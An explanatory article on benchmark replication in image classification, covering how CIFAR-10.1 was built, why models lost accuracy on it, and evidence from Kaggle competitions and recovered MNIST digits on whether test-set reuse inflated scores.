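# Why image classifiers lose accuracy on new images: benchmark replication, distribution shift and deployment

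## What does an accuracy score on a test set promise?

Image classifiers are programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "truck" or "airplane". To build one, engineers gather photographs, pay people to label them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels. Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are shared collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are two of the most widely used. In 2018 four researchers built a second set of test images for CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedure, and deep-learning models with excellent published scores lost 4 to 10 percentage points on it (a fall from 93% to 85% is 8 percentage points). The drop was surprising because of what the published scores were supposed to measure.

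### Training, testing and chance

A classifier's score on its own training images is a poor guide to how well it will label new ones. A program that merely stored every training photograph with its label would get all of them right, and Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* that deep neural networks usually do reach 100% on their training images. Researchers therefore keep some labelled images, called the test set, out of training and score the finished model on those. The model's accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly.

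The images in a test set stand in for all the other images of the same kind that the model might be given. Researchers want to know the model's population accuracy, which is its accuracy over the whole distribution from which the test images came. Formally, they assume a probability distribution over pairs of an image and its correct label. The population error is the probability that the model mislabels a pair drawn from this distribution, and the test error is the fraction of the test set that it mislabels.

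A few thousand randomly drawn images can represent an unlimited supply for the same reason that an opinion poll can represent an electorate. The classifier has probability p of getting each image right, where p is its population accuracy. Over n images, the share it gets right typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 90% and n at 2,000, this is roughly 0.7 percentage points, and about 95% of test sets would give a score within twice that distance of p. Recht and colleagues use a slightly more cautious method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 88.6% to 91.3% for a score of 90% on 2,000 images. The "95%" means that if someone drew many test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the population accuracy.

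The interval narrows slowly as the test set grows, because the margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. On the 10,000 test images of the original CIFAR-10, the margin is about 0.6 points either way for a model at 90% and 0.3 points for a model at 97%. Chance can therefore explain a difference of a few tenths of a point between two leading models, but not a drop of 8 points.

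Test accuracy and its confidence interval are reliable only if the test images are a random sample from the distribution in question and the model does not depend on those images. The model can depend on them through training, or because someone chose the version that happened to score best on them. The interval accounts only for random variation in which images were sampled, so it does not widen if either condition fails.

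### Where the images came from

Nobody can write down "all photographs of cats" as a probability distribution, so in practice a benchmark's distribution is whatever its collection procedure tends to produce. The details of that procedure determine what kind of images a benchmark score applies to.

CIFAR-10 is a cleaned-up subset of a much larger and messier collection, which Torralba, Fergus and Freeman describe in *80 million tiny images*. They searched seven image search engines for all of the roughly 75,000 non-abstract nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Over eight months they downloaded 97 million pictures, and they kept 79 million after removing repeats under the same word and pictures of a single colour. They shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels to make storage practical. At that size, people in their experiments could still name the scene in a colour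 picture more than 80% of the time.

Each picture in Tiny Images was labelled with the search word that had retrieved it, and such labels are often wrong. In a hand-checked sample, label accuracy fell after the hundredth search result and settled at about 44%. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, give a lower figure, estimating that only 10 to 25% of the Tiny Images pictures are clean. The collection also had a bias that correct labels would not have removed. Torralba and colleagues acknowledge that objects in web pictures tend to be fairly large and near the middle of the frame. Tiny Images has since been retracted, though CIFAR-10 is still in use. The UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page attributes the retraction to sensitive information among pictures taken from the web.

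To build a benchmark from this material, Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton chose ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. For each class they listed the more specific WordNet terms under it, such as "Chihuahua" under "dog", and paid students to pick suitable pictures from those filed under these terms. The students' instruction sheet ruled out, for instance, pictures with two objects of the class. The researchers then checked the students' labels and removed near-duplicates. They published the resulting 60,000 images, 6,000 per class, in 2009. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the test set consists of 10,000 images, 1,000 selected at random from each class, and the other 50,000 are for training.

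A CIFAR-10 score measures accuracy on an unusual population of images. When Recht and colleagues traced the images back to the search words used to find them, the most common one in the airplane class was "stealth bomber", and "stealth fighter" was third. A high score on that class is evidence of accuracy on that mix of aircraft, and only indirect evidence of accuracy on the planes at an airport.

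ImageNet also began with WordNet and search engines, but its makers kept the pictures at full resolution and had far more of them checked by hand. Deng and colleagues searched for each concept's synonyms. Search engines return only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team also added words from the parent concept (for the whippet, a breed of dog, "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave an average of over 10,000 candidates per concept. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a set of candidates with a definition of the concept and marked the pictures that contained it.

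Workers disagreed more about some concepts than others, so the team had at least ten people vote on a first sample of pictures for each concept and used the results to set how much agreement to require for the rest. Two yes votes and no objections gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. A picture entered the database once it passed the threshold for its concept. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the search query had already determined each picture's label, so workers only confirmed or rejected that label and never had to name what they saw.

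The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of "ImageNet". One is the full database, which grew to more than 14 million images. The other, which practitioners usually intend, is the classification benchmark from the 2012 edition of a yearly competition, with 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the competition's organisers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found five labelling errors. They were checking whether the named object was in the picture, not what else the picture showed.

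ImageNet's organisers never released the labels of the 100,000 test images and limited how often a team could submit answers for scoring. Most researchers have therefore reported accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. In discussions of ImageNet, "test set" nearly always means these validation images.

### A random split and a second collection

Krizhevsky and his colleagues gathered one pool of CIFAR-10 images and split it at random into training and test sets. The pool's oddities, such as the stealth bombers and the taste of the student annotators, therefore went into both sets, which differ only by chance. A random split ensures this even if nobody knows what the oddities are.

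Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested that guarantee. They split the 50,000 training images into five class-balanced parts and used each part in turn as the test set, training on the other four parts plus the original test images. They retrained three networks on each of the five splits, and every score was within a percentage point of that network's original result. For example, a network that scored 93.6% on the original test set scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five substitutes. The original test images were evidently no easier than the training images.

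The guarantee covers less for ImageNet. Russakovsky and colleagues took the training images from the existing database, collected more images by the same strategy, and randomly split only the new images into validation and test sets. Recht and colleagues add that the training images came from several search engines, while the validation images came almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A validation score is still a sound estimate of population accuracy, because that requires only that the test images be a random sample of the population. But that population differs slightly from the one the model trained on, and the published scores already reflect any accuracy lost to the difference.

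The ideal source for a new test set years later would be a portion of the original pool that was split off at random at the start and kept unused. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for either benchmark, and they recommend that makers of future datasets keep one, which they call a "super hold-out". Without one, the only option is a replication test set, which is made by repeating the whole original procedure with the same source, the same search words and the same instructions for new annotators.

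Repeating the collection procedure can bring the new distribution close to the old one but cannot guarantee that the two are the same. Different people judge which pictures are clear enough to keep. The first collectors may have used up the good pictures and left the doubtful ones. If the new photographs are also more recent, the objects may have changed, as cars and mobile phones have since the late 2000s. Distribution shift is a systematic difference of this sort between the images used to train or test a model and the images it classifies later. The term covers both large changes, such as a move from holiday snapshots to hospital scans, and small ones that nobody can spot by looking at the pictures.

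### Splitting the difference between two scores

When a model does worse on a replication test set than on the original, then, several things may have happened at once. Recht and colleagues separate them with a short piece of algebra. Let S be the old test set and D the distribution behind it, let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its distribution, and write L for the model's error rate on any of the four. Then

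L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The equation holds for any values, because L(D) and L(D′) are each added once and subtracted once. It is useful because the difference in each bracket has its own cause.

The last bracket, L(D′) − L(S′), is the generalisation gap. It compares the model's error over the new distribution with its error on the new images sampled from it. Nobody had those images when the model was built, so the two errors can differ only through random sampling, and statistics alone can bound the difference. For 10,000 new images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most 1 percentage point either way, and the 99.99% interval at most 2. The bound doesn't cover a new collection procedure that systematically favours harder images, because that effect is part of the difference between D and D′.

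L(S) − L(D) is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the old test error understates the error over the old distribution. For a model with no connection to the old test set, the same statistical bound would apply. However, researchers commonly adjust a model's settings until its test score improves, and they build on other people's designs because those designs scored well on the same images. Any resulting inflation of test scores is called adaptive overfitting. It can arise without any cheating. If twenty versions of a network all had a population accuracy of 93% and made their errors independently, the best of them would score about 93.5% on 10,000 test images by luck alone, and its makers would publish that version. The ordinary confidence interval does not account for this selection.

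The middle bracket, L(D) − L(D′), is the distribution gap, which is how much harder or easier the new distribution is for this model, apart from the effects of chance and test-set reuse. Testing on more new images would measure the gap's effect more precisely but would not shrink it. Nobody can calculate the gap in advance, because no exact description of either distribution exists.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 7% of the old test images and 15% of 2,000 new ones, and its true error rates are 8% over the old distribution and 14.5% over the new. The difference of −8 points then consists of an adaptivity gap of −1, a distribution gap of −6.5 and a generalisation gap of −0.5. In a real study, we would know only the 7% and the 15%. With 2,000 new images, chance in the new draw accounts for at most about 1.6 points, at 95% confidence, so the other two gaps must together make up at least about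 6.4 points, but we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributes. Recht and colleagues therefore scored dozens of models from a decade of research on both the old and the new images. Later models had more opportunity to benefit from reuse of the old test set, so adaptive overfitting should have affected them most.

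## What did the 2018 study of CIFAR-10 do, and what did it find?

Recht and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 because its makers had documented how they built it and because it was widely used. Only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was more common at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers had competed for years on the same 10,000 test images, so adaptive overfitting had had plenty of opportunity to develop. Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, also still had unused pictures under the same search words. The four researchers used these pictures to build a replication test set of 2,021 images, which later papers call CIFAR-10.1.

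### How the researchers built CIFAR-10.1

Every picture in CIFAR-10 has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so the researchers could find each one's search word by matching identical pixels. They listed the 25 most common search words in each of the ten classes, which together account for more than 95% of CIFAR-10. They left out the rarer words because learning them does little to improve a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, so including too many would by itself have made the new test set harder.

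The researchers gave each search word nearly the same share of the new set as it has in the original. "Tabby cat" pictures make up 1.78% of both sets, and "stealth bomber" pictures make up 0.94% of the new set and 0.92% of the original. No listed word differs by more than about 0.05 percentage points, which is one picture in 2,021. Even unexpected words match, such as "nougat", which supplied a few pictures to the cat class in both sets. These shares matter because pictures in the same class can look very different. Fire trucks are mostly red, for instance, so a test set with more fire trucks and fewer dump trucks could change a classifier's accuracy on trucks.

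Two of the four authors, both graduate students, took over the roles of the paid student annotators and the researchers who had checked their choices. The one acting as annotator followed the original instruction sheet. For each search word, a custom interface first showed the annotator the pictures already in CIFAR-10, then the remaining Tiny Images pictures to choose from. The annotator selected about 9,000 candidates.

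The author acting as reviewer checked all the candidates and removed any that seemed unclear or broke the instructions. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that some of these judgements are subjective. If too few pictures remained for a word, the annotator selected more. The annotator had to look through every available picture for only one word, "alley cat", which supplies about 0.3% of CIFAR-10.

The researchers drew a random sample from the remaining candidates, with the right number of pictures for each search word. They then inspected the ten images most similar to each sampled image, and discarded the sampled image if it nearly duplicated another new image or one in CIFAR-10. Without this check, a classifier could have labelled some of the new images from memory. The researchers drew replacements from the same search words and repeated the check until the set stopped changing.

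The researchers did not run any classifiers on the new images while collecting them. Knowing which candidates the models got wrong could have influenced which ones they kept, even unintentionally.

The researchers thus kept the collection conditions as close to the original as they could. The new photographs were no more recent than the original ones, because the Tiny Images team had downloaded them all before CIFAR-10 existed. The new test set differed in who chose the images, when they chose them (about nine years later) and which pictures were left to choose from.

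Some search words may have had few good pictures left. If "tabby cat" accounts for 1.78% of all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, the students had already taken nearly 1,070 pictures filed under it, and they may well have taken the clearest ones. Tiny Images holds only about 1,000 to 2,500 pictures per word, and many of those don't show the thing named. Recht and colleagues tried to limit this problem by keeping the new set small, so they needed only 36 tabby cats. Their reviewer also removed unclear pictures, which would tend to make the new set easier. We can't tell from the procedure alone whether this effect was larger than the effect of having fewer clear pictures to choose from.

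### How much accuracy the models lost

The researchers tested 30 classifiers on both the old and the new images, and all 30 did worse on the new ones. Twenty-six were deep neural networks, and for nearly all of these the researchers used code that others had published. The other four used an older method called random features, which takes small patches of images as fixed filters and learns only how to combine their outputs.

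The table shows six of them. Shake-Shake with Cutout had the best original score. Shake-Shake randomly mixes the outputs of parallel branches of the network during training, and Cutout blanks out a random square of each training picture. DARC is a network trained with an extra penalty meant to improve generalisation. ResNet-110 is a 110-layer version of a widely used design, and AlexNet is the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the pictures, such as mirror images.

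| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy (95% interval) | Drop in points | New error rate ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% (91.8–94.0) | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| DARC | 96.6% | 89.5% (88.1–90.8) | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% (83.5–86.7) | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet, with data augmentation | 88.5% | 77.5% (75.7–79.3) | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Random features, 32,000 filters | 83.3% | 67.9% (65.9–70.0) | 15.4 | 1.9 |
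| AlexNet, without data augmentation | 82.0% | 68.9% (66.8–70.9) | 13.1 | 1.7 |

ResNet-110 scored 85.2% on the new images, about the same as the best random-features model scored on the old ones (85.6%). Its drop was therefore about as large as the advantage this deep network had over a much simpler method on the old images. Faulty code is an unlikely cause, because two separate implementations of VGG, another common network design, lost similar amounts (8.1 and 8.3 points).

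The original scores were a good guide to the new ones. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 30 pairs of scores:

new accuracy ≈ 1.62 × original accuracy − 65.5

with both accuracies in per cent. For a model at 82% on the old images, the formula predicts 67.3% on the new ones, a drop of nearly 15 points. For a model at 97% it predicts 91.6%, a drop of little more than 5. If every model had lost the same amount, the slope would have been 1. A slope of 1.62 means that a lead of 1 point on the old images corresponds to a lead of about 1.6 points on the new ones. Shake-Shake with Cutout, for example, was 3.6 points ahead of ResNet-110 on the original test set and 7.8 points ahead on the new one, whereas adaptive overfitting should have made the newer model's lead shrink. The ranking hardly changed, and no model moved by more than four places.

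Individual models deviate a little from the line. Adding Cutout to a Shake-Shake network improved its accuracy by 0.12 points on the old images and about 1.5 points on the new ones. This is weak evidence that Cutout helps more on new images than the line predicts, because the confidence intervals of the two versions overlap. Adding Cutout to a Wide ResNet improved its accuracy by about 1 point on the old images and 2.2 on the new, which is close to the line.

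The best models lost the fewest percentage points of accuracy, but a model that loses fewer points can still have a larger relative increase in errors. The error rate of AlexNet without data augmentation rose from 18.0% to 31.1%, a factor of 1.7. DARC's rose from 3.4% to 10.5%, a factor of 3.1 and the largest of any model, even though DARC adds a penalty meant to improve generalisation. Someone who relied on DARC's published score would expect about 34 mistakes in every 1,000 images and would get 105. Both measures are correct, but the ratio is more informative for anyone who has to deal with the mistakes.

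### Why the reported range varies

The abstract of the 2018 paper gives a drop of 4 to 10 points "for a broad range of deep learning models", while the discussion gives 4 to 15 points for all models, including random features. The abstract's range doesn't cover the two versions of AlexNet, which are deep networks and lost 11 and 13 points. The other 24 deep networks lost between 4.1 and 8.8 points.

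In their 2019 paper, Recht and colleagues give a range of 3 to 15 points, using the same new images but a slightly different list of 34 models. They dropped the AlexNet without data augmentation and added five networks trained with AutoAugment, a method that automatically searches for useful ways to alter training pictures. The best of these scored 98.4% on the old images and 95.5% on the new ones, a drop of 2.9 points. Changing the models also raised the slope of the line from 1.62 to 1.69. In the abstract of a 2019 conference talk, Recht and colleagues write that many models drop "around 10%", a rounded figure for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet together.

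### Chance, class balance and near-duplicates

The drops are too large for chance to be the main explanation. The confidence intervals in the table extend only about 1 to 2 points either way, and the drop for ResNet-110 is about ten times the difference that chance would typically produce between two such scores. Even for the AutoAugment network, which lost only 2.9 points, the intervals for the old and new accuracy do not overlap. The agreement between models is weaker evidence against chance, because they all labelled the same new pictures, and a set that happened to be hard would have lowered every model's score.

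The random split in 2009 could also have put unusually easy pictures into the original test set by chance. The researchers ruled this out by cross-validation. They retrained the networks on five other splits of CIFAR-10, and the networks scored about as well on the substitute test sets as on the original, and usually slightly better. But the substitute test sets all came from the pictures that the students chose before 2009, so cross-validation cannot detect a difference between those pictures and the ones chosen in 2018.

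CIFAR-10.1 had one known imbalance. The rare search words the researchers left out were disproportionately words for ships, so ships made up only 8% of the new set instead of 10%. The researchers built another version with exactly 200 images per class, using the 50 most common words in each. Most models did slightly better on it, typically by about 0.3 points and always by less than 0.8. ResNet-110 gained 0.2 points, while the drop for Shake-Shake with Cutout shrank only from 4.1 points to 4.0. Class imbalance therefore explains very little of the drop in accuracy.

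Near-duplicates were a more plausible explanation for the drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues had strictly removed them from the new set, and while doing so they noticed that many pictures in the original test set nearly repeated a training image. They counted two pictures as near-duplicates if both showed the same object in the same pose, even if the zoom, colours or exact position differed. By this standard, about 800 of the 10,000 original test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Most models classified 99% to 100% of these correctly, presumably because they had been trained on almost identical images.

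How much could this have inflated the original scores? Take a model with 93% accuracy on the old test set, and suppose that it got every near-duplicate right. Let x be its accuracy on the remaining 92% of the images. Then

0.93 = 0.92x + 0.08 × 1

which gives x = 0.85 / 0.92 ≈ 0.924. The near-duplicates raised the score from about 92.4% to 93%, or by 0.6 points, while models of this kind lost 8 to 9 points on the new set. The effect is small because a model at 93% would have got most of those 800 images right anyway. It could be larger for weaker models. For the AlexNet at 82%, the same calculation gives at most 1.6 points, out of a drop of 13. Near-duplicates and class balance together account for less than 1 of the 8.3 points that ResNet-110 lost.

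### Retuning and retraining

Researchers often adjust a network's settings to improve its test score, so the published settings might have suited the old test images in particular. To find out, the study's researchers retrained a VGG network with 175 combinations of settings. They tried every combination of seven values for the learning rate (how far each training step changes the network), five for dropout (how much of the network is randomly switched off at each step) and five for weight decay (how strongly training discourages large internal numbers).

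The best combination raised accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8%. The true gain is probably smaller, because 85.8% is the best of many results on the same new images and so includes some luck. The experiment makes it unlikely that settings that transferred badly caused the drop, at least for these three settings and this network. It did not test whether years of selection had fitted the network's basic design to the old test set.

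Another possibility was that the new pictures differed from the old ones in some way that a network could learn. Recht and colleagues split CIFAR-10.1 in half at random, added 1,010 of its images to the 50,000 training images, retrained the VGG network and tested it on the other 1,011. They did this with two different splits and got accuracies of 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. They conclude that either there is no large shift between the two sets or the network could not learn it.

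This experiment could only have detected a large improvement. The added images made up just 2% of the training set, and with about 1,000 test images the margin of error is more than 2 percentage points either way. A thousand extra examples might have been enough for the network to adjust if the new pictures shared a simple peculiarity, such as an unusual colour balance, but would probably have helped very little if the new set just had more animals in awkward poses or objects against confusing backgrounds.

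For the 2019 paper, Recht and colleagues also tested a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to fool a classifier. Its old and new scores fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary networks, so it lost about as much accuracy as any other model with the same original score.

### Can a classifier tell the two sets apart?

In the 2019 paper, the researchers looked more directly for a difference between the old and new images. They trained networks to identify which of the two test sets a picture came from, using 1,600 pictures from each set for training and 400 from each for testing. They tried two sizes of ResNet, both from scratch and starting from a network that had already learned the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The best accuracy was 53.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.6% to 56.6%, so it may have been no better than guessing, which would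 give 50%.

This makes it unlikely that the new pictures share any obvious feature that sets them apart. However, the test could easily have missed a difference between the two sets large enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

Suppose that a classifier mislabels 7% of the old pictures and 15% of the new ones, and that the sets differ only in how many of these hard pictures they contain. A program that recognised hard pictures perfectly, and assigned them to the new set and all others to the old set, would be right about 15% of the new pictures and 93% of the old ones, or 54% overall. This is well inside the confidence interval for the best network. A shift that lowers accuracy by 8 points can therefore be barely detectable by a program that is given one picture at a time, even if it recognises hard pictures perfectly.

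Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a distribution shift, although their experiments that looked for a shift found none. The two are compatible because those experiments were suited to finding a large or uniform difference between the sets. The annotators in 2018 could still have accepted a somewhat higher proportion of difficult pictures than the annotators before 2009, which is the kind of difference the researchers suspect. They suspect it because the other explanations are weak. On CIFAR-10, they did not test it by varying how the annotators chose pictures and measuring the effect.

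### Are the new images harder for people?

If the new pictures were harder, people might have found them harder too, so the researchers began by looking at the ones that no model labelled correctly. They judged all of these valid and recognisable, but acknowledged that they might be biased because they had chosen the pictures themselves.

They therefore recruited nine graduate students from three research groups at the University of California, Berkeley, to label roughly the hardest 5% of each set, meaning the pictures that the most models got wrong. The students saw these 500 old and 115 new pictures in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

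The new pictures were no harder for these students than the old ones; the students averaged 78.0% on the new pictures and 77.2% on the old. Five did better on the new pictures and four on the old. Their scores ranged from 71% to 84% on the new pictures and from 67% to 85% on the old, so many of the pictures the models misclassified were also hard for people. Recht and colleagues suggest that the new pictures are harder only for the models, but they describe the experiment as preliminary.

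That caution is justified because 115 new pictures is a small sample. One student's score of 83% has a 95% confidence interval from 74.2% to 89.8%. Averaging over nine students reduces the effect of individual differences but does not enlarge the sample of pictures, because they all saw the same 115. Nine graduate students in electrical engineering and computer science are also a narrow sample of people.

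The choice of pictures also limits the experiment. ResNet-110 mislabelled about 300 of the 2,021 new images, so at least 185 of its mistakes were on pictures the students never saw. Some of those may be slightly harder for people as well as for models. A random sample from each set would have given a more direct answer but needed many more pictures, because people make few mistakes on easy ones. The experiment makes it unlikely that the hardest new pictures were far harder for people than the hardest old ones, but it can't exclude a difference of a few percentage points, or a difference among the other 95% of the pictures.

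### CIFAR-10.2 and the withdrawal of Tiny Images

A single replication depends heavily on the two people who chose the pictures, since another pair might have had a different idea of what counts as a clear picture of a frog. For their 2020 paper *Harder or Different?*, Lu and others made a second replication of CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10.2. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how accuracy on one image set relates to accuracy on others, reports that they again took pictures from Tiny Images and closely followed the original procedure, but with different annotators from those of CIFAR-10.1. CIFAR-10.2 has 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images.

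*Accuracy on the Line* attributes the distribution shift in both CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 to changes in how human annotators filtered the images, which agrees with what Recht and colleagues suspected. This explanation is based on how the datasets were made, not on a separate experiment showing that the filtering caused the drop in accuracy.

Performance is also about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, according to *Deephys* (2023), which presents a tool for examining what individual units in a neural network respond to. The units responded to nearly the same features in both sets, but the researchers found many more mislabelled and difficult pictures among those the network confused in CIFAR-10.2.

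CIFAR-10.2 shows that accuracy can drop with other annotators too, but it is weaker evidence that correctly labelled new pictures are harder. If some of its labels are wrong, a classifier will be marked wrong on those pictures even when it names the object correctly. CIFAR-10.2 also needed about six times as many pictures as CIFAR-10.1, so its annotators may have had to accept more doubtful ones. Recht and colleagues had kept CIFAR-10.1 small to avoid this problem.

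Researchers can no longer answer the question by drawing more test sets from Tiny Images. According to Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020), Torralba, Fergus and Freeman announced on 29 June 2020 that they had taken the dataset offline. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credits the withdrawal to work by Abeba Birhane, a PhD student who had found slurs among the dataset's labels. The images had been collected by searching for WordNet nouns, some of which were derogatory.

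In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators said that 80 million pictures were too many to check by hand and that people often cannot make out what such small pictures show. Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist sexist vulgar labels* reports that the withdrawal is permanent. The university asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 can still serve as test sets, but no one can now run the most direct test of the annotator explanation for CIFAR-10 without going against the creators' request. That test would be to have several independent teams choose from the same leftover pictures and then compare how models score on each team's selection.

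## Had years of reusing the same test set inflated the scores?

Recht and colleagues concluded that reusing the CIFAR-10 test images for years was not the main cause of the drop, because the newest models lost the least accuracy. Two later studies, one of online competitions and one of handwritten digits, compared reused test examples with unused ones from nearly the same distribution and found little inflation in the scores.

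### How reuse could inflate a score

Researchers reuse test sets because, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes it, the justification for a new algorithm depends largely on beating the best existing score on a relevant benchmark.

Part of each winning score is luck, but that part grows very slowly with the number of attempts. In the earlier example of equally good networks at 93%, the best of twenty scored about 0.5 points too high. The best of 100 would score about 0.6 points too high on average, the best of 10,000 about 1 point, and the best of a million about 1.2 points. Picking the best score cannot by itself explain a drop of 8 points.

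Feedback from the test set can do more damage, because every score gives a little information about the labels. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a competition with secret labels, each either 0 or 1. The attacker submits lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes the majority guess for each example. Each list kept is slightly better than a coin toss on the scored examples, and the vote combines these advantages. By a rough calculation, with 4,000 scored labels, the best of 400 random lists would be right about 52% of the time, but a majority vote of the better half would be right about 57% of the time. On any other examples, the vote would still be no better than a coin toss.

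The inflation from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of scored examples. If the attacker had to choose all the submissions in advance, the inflation would grow only in proportion to √(log k / n), which is far smaller when k is large. Image researchers do something milder than this attack when they combine several design choices because each one raised the test score.

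### Why a slope above 1 counts against overfitting

If reuse had inflated scores, it would probably have inflated the newest models' scores most. Their accuracy on the original images would have kept rising while their accuracy on new images levelled off. On a graph of new accuracy against original accuracy, the slope would fall below 1, or to 0 in the extreme case.

Recht and colleagues instead found slopes of about 1.7 on CIFAR-10.1 (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76) and about 1.1 (1.07 to 1.19) on ImageNetV2, their replication test set for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 is small enough for many groups to experiment on with little compute, so models had probably been tuned more to its test set than to ImageNet's. If tuning were the problem, CIFAR-10 should have had the lower slope, but its slope was higher.

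The argument has a weakness, because nobody knows what slope the new images would have produced without any overfitting. Suppose the new images double every model's true error rate. An older model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 80% on them, and a newer one with 95% would score 90%, which gives a slope of 2. If reuse had inflated the newer model's original score from 95% to 96%, the slope would be 10/6, or about 1.7, which is still well above 1. A steep slope therefore doesn't rule out some overfitting, though in this example overfitting accounts for only 1 of the 6 points the newer model loses.

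Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that the slope would not reveal overfitting if reuse had raised every model's score by roughly the same amount, because newer models would keep their full lead on the new images. This is plausible for small amounts of inflation, since the gain from lucky attempts grows slowly. In the example of models at 93%, the first 100 attempts add about 0.6 points and the next 9,900 add only about 0.3 more, so models published years apart could have similar inflation.

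To detect inflation that all models share, researchers would need a super hold-out, a randomly chosen reserve of images that has never been used. Neither benchmark is known to have one. It would come from the same distribution as the old test set, so only reuse could explain a difference larger than chance. With 10,000 images in each set and a model at 93%, chance produces differences of up to about 0.7 points, at 95% confidence. A hidden set of that size could easily reveal an inflation of several points, but not one of a few tenths of a point.

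### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, creates a reserve of this kind for each one. It divides the test examples into a public and a private part, usually at random. Competitors submit predictions for all the examples without knowing which part each belongs to. Until the deadline they see only their public scores, so they can tune their models to the public part but not to the private part. Kaggle then uses the private scores to choose the winner.

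Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They focused on the 34 scored by accuracy. In 29 of these, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within about 2 points, and the gaps were spread roughly evenly around zero, as expected from chance.

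The other five had larger gaps, but they had flaws that could explain the gaps. One did not have a properly random split. Three had a public or private part of only about 90 to 210 examples, and the fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people.

Overfitting should be worst among the top submissions, so the researchers repeated the comparison for the top 10%. Of the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions (between 5,859 and 35,247 each), two showed little sign of a gap. The other two had gaps of about 1 point. In one, the top submissions did worse on the private part of the test set, as expected from overfitting, and in the other they did better.

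A more sensitive test found possible traces of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how likely a random split was to produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In most of the four competitions, unlikely gaps were more common than chance would produce. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as would be expected from overfitting. However, the calculation treats submissions as independent, although competitors share one split and often use the same software. With very large test sets, even a tiny gap counts as unlikely.

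The Kaggle results may understate the risk of adaptive overfitting on CIFAR-10, because Kaggle hides the test labels and limits how often a team can submit, while anyone can download the CIFAR-10 labels and score any number of models. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against it, and the CIFAR-10 test set has exactly that many.

### The lost MNIST digits

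MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, is a closer parallel, because researchers have scored models on its 10,000 public test digits since the 1990s. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 later went missing. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed them from the original government collection. They adjusted their image processing until it reproduced the known training digits almost exactly. As a check, they tested a network on their reconstruction of the 10,000 public digits. Its error rate was 0.81%, compared with 0.82% on the originals.

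They then tested several methods on the 50,000 recovered digits. The table includes three older methods not designed specifically for images: nearest neighbours, which labels a digit by finding the most similar training digits; a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between classes; and a simple neural network with one hidden layer. LeNet5 is an early image network from the 1990s, and the last row shows three modern networks combined.

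| Method | Error on the 10,000 public digits | Error on the 50,000 recovered digits | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% | 0.24 |
| Simple neural network | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 |
| LeNet5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 |
| Best combination | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 |

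Every method did slightly worse on the recovered digits, but none lost more than about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Because error rates were already low, these losses were larger in relative terms, and VGG-11 made over 40% more errors. The methods ranked in almost the same order, and the best one on the public digits was also the best on the recovered ones.

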